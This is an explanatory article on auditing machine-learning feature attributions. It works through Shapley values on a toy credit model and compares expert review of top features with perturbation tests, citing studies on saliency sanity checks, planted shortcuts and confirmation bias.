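# Auditing model explanations: expert review of top features, perturbation tests and confirmation bias

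## What a feature attribution says and what it means for it to be faithful

A feature attribution is a set of numbers that divides the credit for one prediction of a machine-learning model among the parts of the input. Attributions are part of explainable AI, the study of how people can understand and oversee models too complex to read directly. Lenders, hospitals and software developers use them to find out why a model rejected a loan application, flagged a scan or misclassified a sentence. A wrong attribution can look as sensible as a correct one, so anyone who audits a model needs ways to test its attributions.

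A trained model here is a function that takes an input and returns a number called the score, such as the probability that a borrower will default or that a scan contains a tumour. During training, an algorithm adjusts the function until its scores fit a large set of examples with known answers. Features are the separate parts of the input that an explanation refers to. A feature is a column such as income in a table of loan applicants, a pixel or region in an image, or a word in a text.

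Some models, such as short decision trees, need no separate explanation because a person can follow them from top to bottom. For most others, developers run a second procedure on the trained model to produce a post hoc explanation. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, doubt that a sharp line separates the two kinds of model and prefer to speak of a continuum from easy to hard to explain. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define a post hoc explanation more precisely, as a simpler model that approximates the original. The question of faithfulness arises because that approximation can be good or bad.

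### A credit score worked through

Suppose a lender's model gives each applicant this default-risk score:

s = 0.10 + 0.30D + 0.10U + 0.20UP

D is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, U is 1 if card use is high, and P is 1 if the applicant's postcode carries a flag. Otherwise each is 0. The score is 0.70 when all three are 1 and 0.10 when all three are 0. The last term is an interaction, so the postcode flag raises the score only for people whose card use is high. Real credit models are far bigger, but with this toy model anyone can see what it computes and check an explanation against it.

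An attribution for the applicant with all three features has to divide the 0.60 difference between 0.10 and 0.70 among those features. The missed payment gets 0.30, because it adds that amount regardless of the other features. High card use adds 0.10 by itself. The other 0.20 appears only when high card use and the postcode flag occur together, and the formula doesn't determine which of them should get it.

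The Shapley value is a rule for such cases. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. Start with every feature absent and bring the features in one at a time, noting how far each one moves the score as it arrives. Do this for every possible order of arrival and take each feature's average. In symbols:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

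Here N is the set of all d features, S is any set of features that excludes feature i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the features are added in random order. In this example, an absent feature takes the value zero, which is one of several possible baselines.

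With three features there are six orders:

| Order of arrival | D adds | U adds | P adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, U, P | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| D, P, U | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| U, D, P | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| U, P, D | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| P, D, U | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| P, U, D | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.30** | **0.20** | **0.10** |

The Shapley values are therefore 0.30 for the missed payment, 0.20 for high card use and 0.10 for the postcode flag, which sum to 0.60. The 0.20 for the interaction goes to whichever of U and P is added second, so averaging over all the orders splits it evenly between them.

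Lundberg and Lee, whose SHAP method made Shapley values a common tool in machine learning, justified this rule by showing that it gives the only additive attribution that meets three conditions. The attributions plus the baseline score must equal the model's actual score. A feature missing from the input must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall. The theorem determines how to divide the credit once v is fixed, but the analyst must still choose v.

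The exact calculation needs the score for every subset of features, eight of them here, and the number doubles with each feature added. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Beyond that, general-purpose software samples some of the combinations, so many of the Shapley values that people read are estimates. (Decision-tree models are an exception, with a fast exact method.)

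A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), a saliency map shows the size of that gradient at every pixel of an image classifier's input. For the applicant above, if D, U and P could vary continuously, the gradients would be 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20. Card use now ties with the missed payment, and the total is 0.80 instead of 0.60. Both sets of numbers are correct, but they measure different properties of the same formula. Such disagreement is normal. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings).

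An attribution describes only the model, so a value of 0.30 for a missed payment is no evidence that missing a payment causes people to default. It also does not show the interaction. A different model, s = 0.10 + 0.30D + 0.20U + 0.10P, gives this applicant the same score and the same three Shapley values, but in that model the postcode flag counts against everyone who has it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

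*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separated two qualities that earlier papers had often conflated. Faithfulness, which some authors call "fidelity", is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, so it depends on who is reading and what they already believe. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that most definitions of faithfulness remain informal or consist of a particular test.

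All four combinations are possible. Take a credit officer who expects payment history and card use to matter and sees no reason why a postcode should:

| What the officer reads about the applicant | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|
| The missed payment added most, 0.30, and high card use came next with 0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| The postcode flag added 0.10 | Yes | No |
| Missed payment 0.35, high card use 0.25, postcode flag nothing | No | Yes |
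| Postcode flag 0.50, high card use 0.10, missed payment nothing | No | No |

The two faithful rows come from the same attribution. The officer finds one convincing and the other odd only because they show different numbers of its features. Software usually displays a fixed number k of top features, and with k = 2 the officer would not see the postcode. The plausible but unfaithful row adds up to 0.60, so checking the arithmetic would not show that it is unfaithful.

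Jacovi and Goldberg write that a convincing but false explanation may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation as the actual basis for the prediction. They hold every explanation to the same standard, including those from models that their designers call inherently interpretable. Researchers used to read attention weights, which a neural network uses to combine the words of its input, as a direct record of which words mattered, but later studies cast doubt on that reading.

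Jacovi and Goldberg's other main point is that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will depart from it somewhere, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and think it more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. In the credit score example, a method that always gives the postcode zero is wrong about the applicant with all three features, but it is exactly right for anyone whose card use is low, because the term 0.20UP vanishes. The size of the error also matters. For the applicant with all three features, an estimate of 0.31, 0.19 and 0.10 would be close enough not to mislead, but 0.35, 0.25 and 0 would mislead anyone who wanted to know about the postcode.

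Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, called the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete". They studied text classifiers in which one stage selects some words and a second predicts from those words alone. The selected words are a faithful explanation by the usual standard, because the predictor receives nothing else. But the first stage could encode the answer in what it selects, such as commas for one class and full stops for another, without a reader noticing. To test whether this was possible, they trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews it correctly predicted one model's decisions 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. They acknowledge that this does not prove the predictor used the pattern, but the usual definition of faithfulness would allow it to.

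Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, attribute the problem to explanations not specifying how they should be read. A list of top features could mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. For the applicant, "missed payment and high card use" correctly lists the two largest contributions, but it is false as a list of what suffices for a score of 0.70, because those two features alone give 0.50. People have to specify what an explanation is supposed to mean before they can ask whether it is faithful.

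### Who needs a faithful explanation

Developers need faithful explanations to find shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the intended task. Rizzo and colleagues recall a well-known image classifier that recognised huskies by the snow around them. A faithful explanation highlights the snow, so the developer can collect pictures of huskies on grass. If an unfaithful explanation highlights the dog's face instead, the developer will either miss the problem or try to fix something that already works.

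A developer who trains such a model until its explanations look right may overestimate how much the model has improved. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this kind of repair in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. They pasted pictures of clothing onto unrelated photographic backgrounds, planted shortcuts, and trained models with various penalties and rewards. The shortcuts were of three kinds: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the class, or a tint over the whole image. Methods that pushed the attribution onto the garment raised a measure of plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Changing the training images, for instance by also showing the model the garment without its background, raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points where the shortcut could be separated from the garment. Neither better-looking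 explanations nor more robust models reliably scored higher on perturbation-based tests of faithfulness. The images are artificial, which let the researchers know exactly where each shortcut was.

A clinician uses the explanation differently, to decide how far to trust the model on a particular patient. Shanklin and colleagues describe a doctor who checks whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and who may rely on the wrong grounds if the explanation is unfaithful. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) warn that doctors who accept such explanations without checking them may choose the wrong treatment and harm patients. Plausibility does sway doctors. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study of clinicians, one senior doctor said, "If it's a plausible explanation, then obviously I would have to rethink".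 That is reasonable if the explanation describes what the model did, but an unfaithful one leads the doctor to reconsider a diagnosis for reasons the model didn't use.

An implausible explanation may be the one the clinician most needs. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information printed in the background of the image. A heatmap highlighting that text would score badly against an outline of the tumour, but it would correctly show how the flawed model works. The paper's own framework, however, assesses explanation methods for plausibility before faithfulness, and requires a method to pass both before clinicians judge its usefulness. Applied strictly to a flawed model, the framework would reject the method that had exposed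 the flaw.

Faithfulness also matters to the people a decision affects. US lenders who refuse credit must state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, requires that these reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The federal consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the requirement stands. A notice that named only the missed payment and the card use would contain no false statements. But Shapley values don't determine whether a factor worth 0.10 out of 0.60 is a "principal" reason, so they can't establish whether the notice could lawfully omit the postcode.

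An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Better decisions are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

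### Two ways to check

Auditors have two main ways to check an attribution. In an expert review, specialists in the field compare the top features with what they think should matter. The credit officer, for example, would accept the missed payment and question the postcode. In a perturbation test, the auditor changes chosen features, for example by setting the applicant's postcode flag to zero, then runs the model again and compares the change in the score with the change the attribution implies. An expert review measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it cannot measure anything more, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, relays a similar warning about checking only whether an explanation "looks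 reasonable". Experts can still judge whether a model ought to use a feature, which a perturbation test cannot establish. A perturbation test checks faithfulness more directly, but its result depends on which features the auditor changes, what replaces them and how the auditor scores the result. Both checks also depend on people, who may favour evidence for what they already believe.

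## Comparing the top features with what experts expect

Expert reviews are inexpensive, require no knowledge of machine learning, and can catch errors that accuracy figures miss. But reviewers can approve an explanation that has nothing to do with how the model works.

### How to run a review

A review has five steps:

1. Choose the cases. A random sample shows how the model usually behaves, but the auditor should add wrong predictions and cases from groups that are rare in the data.
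2. Compute the attributions for every case with the same method and the same baseline.
3. Take the top k features, ranked by size regardless of sign, so that the list includes features that lower the score.
4. Ask several experts, separately, whether each feature is relevant and whether it should raise or lower the score.
5. Sort the mismatches by how large they are and how far the experts agree with each other, then find out what caused each one.

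For the lender's applicant with all three features, the explanation passes a review with k = 2, because the missed payment and high card use are both relevant and should both raise the risk. The credit officer does not see the postcode. Raising k to 3 would reveal it, and so would reviewing a different applicant. An applicant with high card use and a flagged postcode but no missed payment has a score of 0.40, with Shapley values of 0.20 for card use and 0.10 for the postcode, so the postcode is in the top two. Software could also show how much the displayed features leave out, which is 0.10 of 0.60 for the first applicant.

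Short lists leave out far more in real models. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model on almost 4,000 features to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For three patients, they printed the six terms that raised the predicted risk most, and warned that "six terms cannot tell the full story". They had sorted each patient's terms from the largest increase in risk to the largest decrease, so the top six left out every term that lowered the risk. In their other case study, on pneumonia, the most dangerous feature lowered the predicted risk, so a list like this could have missed it.

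*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of the last two steps, from children's intensive care. The researchers built a model to predict whether doctors would have successfully taken a child off a ventilator 12 hours later. The model consisted of 46 rules, each describing a subgroup of patients. Twenty-five clinicians rated each subgroup's chances of success, compared with those of all the patients, on a five-point scale. The researchers then ranked the rules twice, by the clinicians' average rating and by the subgroup's actual success rate in the training data. They divided the difference in rank by the standard deviation of the ratings, so the rules that stood out most were those where the clinicians agreed with each other and disagreed with the data.

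The clinicians and the data mostly agreed, with an R-squared of 0.66 (1 would be a perfect fit). The largest mismatch was on a rule for children who had spent only 12 hours on the ventilator and were less sedated than average. The clinicians rated these children's chances among the best, but their success rate in the training data was zero. The rate was 20 and 40 per cent in the two sets of patients held back for testing, so the clinicians had found a quirk of the training sample.

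Digitale and colleagues then refitted the model so that mismatched rules counted for less or dropped out. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. The best version did slightly worse than the original at the first hospital (0.814 against 0.817, a difference that could be chance) and slightly better at a second one (0.799 against 0.791). The gain at the second hospital is small and comes from the best of several versions. It suggests that experts can correct a model, but the study compared the clinicians' ratings with outcomes, not with attributions, so it provides no evidence about explanations.

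### Why agreement seems to prove faithfulness

When experts approve the top features, it is tempting to conclude that the explanation is faithful. Lella, Nabi and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural networks for networked analysis of gestational diabetes risk factors*, for instance, give over 80 per cent agreement with domain experts as the result of their "explainability assessments". That figure measures plausibility. To get from there to faithfulness takes an argument like this:

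- The experts know which features matter for the task.
- A good model uses the features that matter, and this model is good.
- If the explanation shows those features, it does so because the model used them.
- Therefore the explanation is faithful.

In practice, the auditor isn't certain that the experts are right or that the model uses the same features they do, and hopes the explanation will help settle both questions.

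### The asthma rule

Experts often know what matters, but the training data may record something different from what they have in mind. The best-known case comes from a large project in the mid-1990s that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model was a set of readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

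Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked doctors about the rule at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, but after thinking it over, they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. That treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide admissions might have sent asthma patients home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

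The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted features. The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and knew several ways to remove it. It chose logistic regression anyway, because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues found evidence that supported this caution. They returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a model that has a separate graph of risk for each feature. The graphs showed the asthma pattern and two others that the 1990s project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. The researchers suspect that these two patterns have the same cause as the asthma pattern. The doctors had no chance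 to question the chest pain pattern in the 1990s because the old set of rules didn't mention chest pain.

This was a success for expert review, since the doctors' surprise exposed a danger that no accuracy figure would have shown. But the asthma pattern was real, and the doctors' judgment and the model's predictions were both correct for different questions. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths should keep the pattern, because people with asthma will go on receiving prompt care. A hospital deciding whom to admit should remove it. Reviewers therefore need to know what the model is for, as well as which features matter in their field.

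The case is weaker evidence for reviewing attributions than it might seem, because the rules and graphs were the models themselves. A doctor who objected to a rule was therefore objecting to part of the model. If the doctors had read a post hoc attribution for one of the neural networks, a strange value for asthma could have come from either the network or the attribution method.

A feature's name can also be misleading about what it records. In the pneumonia data, 91 per cent of patients have a heart rate of 0, which means that nobody measured it or that someone assumed it was normal. A doctor who saw "heart rate" among the top features would probably approve, but for most patients the feature shows only that nobody wrote down a number.

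### Accurate models that use the wrong features

A model that is accurate on ordinary test data does not necessarily use the right features. Dembinsky and colleagues trained models on clothing images with a planted shortcut that matched the correct class in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the images. As the percentage rose, ordinary models did better on test images with the same shortcut and worse on images where the shortcut was random. At all three percentages, models trained with a coloured square in the corner did better when shown only the square than when shown only the garment. Someone choosing by the ordinary test results alone would have picked the models that relied most on the shortcut.

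### Explanations that ignore the model

Even with a sound model and a competent expert, the argument holds only if the explanation shows the right features because the model used them. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this for image classifiers by randomizing the model's weights and checking whether the explanation changed.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random ones. It did this in 17 stages, from the layers nearest the output back towards the input, and recomputed the maps for the same images at each stage. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change a great deal. Plain gradient maps did, and so did maps from GradCAM, a method that works from the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that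 discards negative values on the way back through the network, showed no real change however much of the network was random.

Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. In the map for one test picture, the bird was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation, but the positive and negative values were scrambled. Once the top layers were random, the signed ranking of the pixels had almost no correlation with the original. The bird's outline survives because the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the picture itself shows up in the map.

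Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their Guided Backprop maps for a handwritten zero still marked most of the digit, as a reviewer would hope. Finally, the researchers compared maps with the output of an edge detector, which outlines sharp transitions in a picture without using a model. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output.

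Experts' agreement with an explanation is evidence that it is faithful only to the extent that they would agree less often with an unfaithful one. If experts would approve nine in ten saliency maps from a trained model and also nine in ten edge-detector outputs, their approval of a map is no reason to think it is faithful.

Later work has disputed what a failed randomization test means. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues objected to using the test to rank methods.

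Noisy maps pass the randomization test easily. A method does well if its maps before and after randomization differ greatly, and two maps of unrelated noise are about as dissimilar as maps can be. Plain gradients in deep networks are known to be noisy, which may account for part of their good result.

The other is that randomizing the top layers leaves the rest of the model as it was. Write the model as

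$$f(x)=g(\phi(x))$$

where φ stands for the intact lower layers and g for the randomized upper ones. If φ does not respond to some feature of the input, the whole model cannot respond to it either, whatever g is. In a photograph of someone holding a fish, the lower layers may barely react to the smooth surface of the lake. A faithful map should then leave the lake blank both before and after randomization, and the test would count that similarity against it. Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backprop did much better than plain gradients when they covered parts of the image with blurred patches and compared the change in the score with the map.

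These are good reasons not to rank methods by this test, but they are weaker as a defense of the argument from agreement. The point about intact lower layers does not apply once every layer is random, and Guided Backprop's maps still had not changed at that stage. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also keeps the basic idea that an explanation independent of the model is useless for explaining it. The argument's premise fails because a map can look right even when the network behind it has learned nothing useful.

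### What a match or a mismatch can mean

Suppose that a model is meant to detect arthritis in knee X-rays, but that it may instead rely on a hospital's tag in the image. The example comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. A radiologist who expects the joint to matter could see any of the following:

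| What the model uses | Explanation | What the map highlights | Result of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The joint | Faithful | The joint | Match |
| The joint | Unfaithful | The tag | Mismatch (false alarm) |
| The tag | Faithful | The tag | Mismatch (shortcut found) |
| The tag | Unfaithful | The joint | Match (shortcut hidden) |

The table leaves out some cases. A faithful explanation of the tag-reading model will also produce a match if the image has no tag, or if the tag falls outside the top k as the postcode did. An unfaithful explanation of the sound model can highlight the joint by chance. A sound model with a faithful explanation can still surprise an expert who is mistaken or doesn't know how the hospital collected its data. Auditors usually stop investigating when they see a match, while a mismatch at least gives them something to follow up.

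Attribution maps highlight features the model ignores often enough to matter. Adebayo and colleagues trained some models to rely on a tag and others to ignore it. When they added the tag to images, the first group switched its prediction to the class associated with the tag more than 85 per cent of the time, and the second group less than 10 per cent. They then scored how closely each attribution map resembled a map of the tag alone, where 1 means identical. For plain gradients on X-rays used to estimate bone age, the score was 0.65 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.56 for the one that did not. On photographs of dogs the scores were 0.71 and 0.76, so a reviewer who saw the tag highlighted on one of those photographs would have learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on it.

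### Training a model to produce a match

Agreement is much weaker evidence once a developer trains for it. Two of the training methods that Dembinsky and colleagues compared acted directly on the attribution map. One penalised any attribution outside the garment, and the other rewarded maps that resembled the garment's outline. Both made the maps look much better but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Even that figure is biased upward, because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty or reward to maximise accuracy on the same images they used to measure it.

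The gain in plausibility also depended on the explanation method. The training had acted on gradients, and the improvement was clearest in gradient-based maps. It was weaker and less consistent for three methods that cover parts of the image and measure how the output changes, including a version of SHAP. If the models had really switched to using the garment, one would expect all the methods to show it.

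In one setting, the coloured square matched the class in 95 per cent of the training images, and the model was trained with a combination of methods, including versions that hid the background or the garment. The model became more accurate without the shortcut and relied more on the garment, and its maps highlighted the garment more. But the maps scored worse on a perturbation-based measure of faithfulness, whichever explanation method produced them. Before the repair, the maps could be highly faithful because they marked the square. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the training changed the maps more than it changed the model. They compare the result to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

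The experiment covered only two types of network, and real shortcuts are messier than planted ones. The researchers don't reject this kind of training altogether, and cite work on detecting cracks in materials where the target maps came from the physics of the problem. But an auditor should at least ask whether the developer used the experts' expectations in training. If so, any agreement with those expectations in a later review will be partly a result of the training.

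### Shortcuts that the reviewer does not know about

An expert can object to a shortcut only if it shows up in the explanation and the expert recognises it as one. The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues varied both conditions. The researchers planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background as shortcuts in X-rays and dog photographs. Attribution maps from a model that relied on the tag or the stripes marked them when they were in the image. The blur was much harder to find, even for someone who knew about it.

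A reviewer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. To imitate this, the researchers compared the maps from shortcut models with those from normal models on clean images. They concluded that the maps would not alert anyone to the problem, but the scores don't clearly support this. For three of the four attribution methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak or only slightly better on the paper's own scale. Only Guided Backprop's maps were moderately to highly similar, at 0.64 to 0.75. The scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how much the maps of two normal models differ from each other.

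The more direct evidence is a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. The median ratings were:

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
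|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on something the user has named in advance, such as stripes. Only the people who had both these scores and a warning rejected the shortcut model. Attribution maps made people more doubtful, with a median rating of 3 compared with 4 for those who saw only predictions, but 3 is the middle of the scale. The warning didn't change that median, so knowing about the shortcut helped most when the method let people name it and test for it. The participants were judging dog breeds, and a radiologist looking at X-rays might do better.

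Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They planted a square, a stripe or noise in simple pictures of shapes. For each shortcut, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, then trained a separate classifier to tell the two groups apart from their explanations alone. They tested the classifier on models it had not seen, where guessing would be right half the time. With attribution maps, it was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time on flat shapes and at least 98 per cent of the time on three-dimensional scenes. On the three-dimensional scenes, it was almost as accurate for images that did not contain the shortcut and came from classes unrelated to it.

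Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the similarity scores in the earlier study. In their toy test, attribution maps of pure noise scored 0.996 when compared with clean images, and ideal maps scored 0.991. Adebayo and colleagues had reported a similarity of almost zero between two random images on the same measure, so the measure's values seem to depend heavily on how researchers set it up.

The reply is convincing about the information in the maps, but it gives little support to expert review. The classifier had learned from 70 models with the shortcut and 70 without it, so the shortcut was "unknown" only in the sense that nobody pointed it out in a particular image. An auditor who has one model and doesn't suspect a shortcut has no such training set. Cardozo and colleagues did not test people either, though they report that the maps for unrelated images show no obvious sign that a person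 could use.

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) advise reviewers to start from a list of suspected shortcuts, pick images that contain one, and compute the attributions for the class associated with it. The lender's equivalent would be to write down "postcode" before looking at any attributions, select applicants with the flag, and read the postcode's attribution for each of them, whether or not it ranks in the top two. If the attribution is large, the auditor still has to change the postcode and rerun the model, because these methods can also give a large attribution to a feature that the model ignores.

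## What change in the output an attribution predicts

Removing the postcode flag from the lender's applicant data lowers the applicant's score from 0.70 to 0.50. This drop is twice the flag's Shapley value of 0.10. An auditor who expected a drop of 0.10 would conclude that the explanation was wrong, although the Shapley value is correct. The auditor has to work out what change the attribution implies before running a perturbation test.

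### Three readings of an attribution

People read an attribution in three ways that are easy to confuse:

- The reset effect is how far the output falls if one feature returns to its baseline and the others stay as they are.
- The slope is the feature's gradient, the rate at which a slight change moves the output.
- The share is the feature's Shapley value, its part of the total difference from the baseline output.

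For the applicant with all three features, they come to:

| Feature | Share | Reset effect | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| High card use | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Postcode flag | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Sum** | **0.60** | **0.80** | **0.80** |

The reset effects add up to more than 0.60 because resetting either card use or the postcode flag removes the 0.20 interaction, so their sum includes it twice, while the shares include it only once. Reset effects and slopes agree here only because the score is linear in each feature when the others stay fixed.

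In this model, switching the postcode flag changes a score by either 0.20 or nothing. The flag's attribution of 0.10 is an average over the orders in which features can be added, and no individual score changes by that amount.

Adding up shares doesn't reliably predict what happens to a group of features either. Resetting card use and the postcode together lowers the score by 0.30, which matches the sum of their shares because the interaction is entirely between those two features. Resetting the missed payment and card use lowers it by 0.60, but their shares add up to 0.50. The sum is guaranteed to match the change in the score only when all the features are reset.

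### A curve that rises and then falls

The lender's example separates shares from the other two readings. To separate slopes from reset effects, take a model with one feature x and a baseline of zero:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}0.2+0.12x & 0\le x\le 5\\ 0.8-0.2(x-5) & x>5\end{cases}$$

The output rises from 0.2 at x = 0 to 0.8 at x = 5, then falls by 0.2 per unit. With a single feature, the share and the reset effect both equal f(x) − f(0), which is the value SHAP and integrated gradients return.

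| x | Output | Attribution | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.56 | +0.36 | +0.12 |
| 6 | 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.20 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |

At x = 6 the attribution is positive, but raising x to 7 lowers the output to 0.4, so a positive attribution does not mean that increasing x will increase the output. At x = 8 the attribution is zero, so x would come last in any ranking of features, even though the output is as sensitive to x there as it is at x = 6. Lowering x from 8 to 5 would raise the output by 0.6.

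So a feature can get zero attribution even if the model uses it. With Shapley values and a fixed baseline, a feature that the model doesn't use always gets zero, because changing it never changes the score.

The same mistake is harder to spot with several features. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and a 53-year-old has about zero. The doctor plots the SHAP values for age across many patients, sees that they rise with age, and concludes that the model would give the 43-year-old a higher risk if that patient were older.

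A feature's SHAP values can rise across patients even when increasing that feature for one patient lowers the prediction. In one example, the SHAP values for age rose across similar patients, but when researchers changed one patient's age and nothing else, the predicted risk fell as age increased. A plot of the SHAP values for age shows only one term of the sum that makes up the prediction. Changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and these changes can outweigh the rise in the SHAP value for age.

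The doctor's reading is correct for additive models, which are sums of separate functions of one feature each. In these models, a feature's SHAP value depends only on that feature, so the plot shows exactly how the prediction responds to it. The second credit model from earlier, in which the postcode flag counts against everyone who has it, is additive, and removing the flag does lower the score by 0.10. In the original model, removing it lowers the score by 0.20. Both models give the applicant the same score and Shapley values, so nobody could tell from those numbers which model the lender uses.

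### What stands in for an absent feature

All these calculations set an absent feature to zero. Other baselines change both the attribution and the prediction that a test should check. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, classify Shapley values by what they put in place of an absent feature:

| Baseline | What replaces an absent feature | Main drawback |
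|---|---|---|
| Fixed | One chosen value, such as zero or the average | The result depends heavily on the choice |
| Uniform | Any value in a range, all equally likely | Ignores how common each value is |
| Marginal | Values from randomly chosen real cases | Breaks the link between absent and present features |
| Independent marginals | Each feature's value drawn separately | Also breaks the links among the absent features |
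| Conditional | Values typical of cases that share the present features | Hard to estimate with many features |
| Counterfactual | Values from cases with some other output, such as approved loans | Can vary a lot and take a long time to compute |

The three that matter most here have these value functions, where x′ is the fixed baseline and a bar over S means the features outside S:

$$v_{\text{fixed}}(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$$

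$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$$

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$$

Suppose one in five of the lender's applicants has missed a payment. With a marginal baseline, the attribution for a missed payment is 0.30 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.24 instead of 0.30, because the comparison is now with applicants in general. Someone who has never missed a payment gets −0.06 instead of zero. An auditor who tests the 0.24 by setting D to zero will see a drop of 0.30 and again wrongly conclude that the attribution is incorrect. The test that matches this baseline replaces D with the values of other applicants and averages the results.

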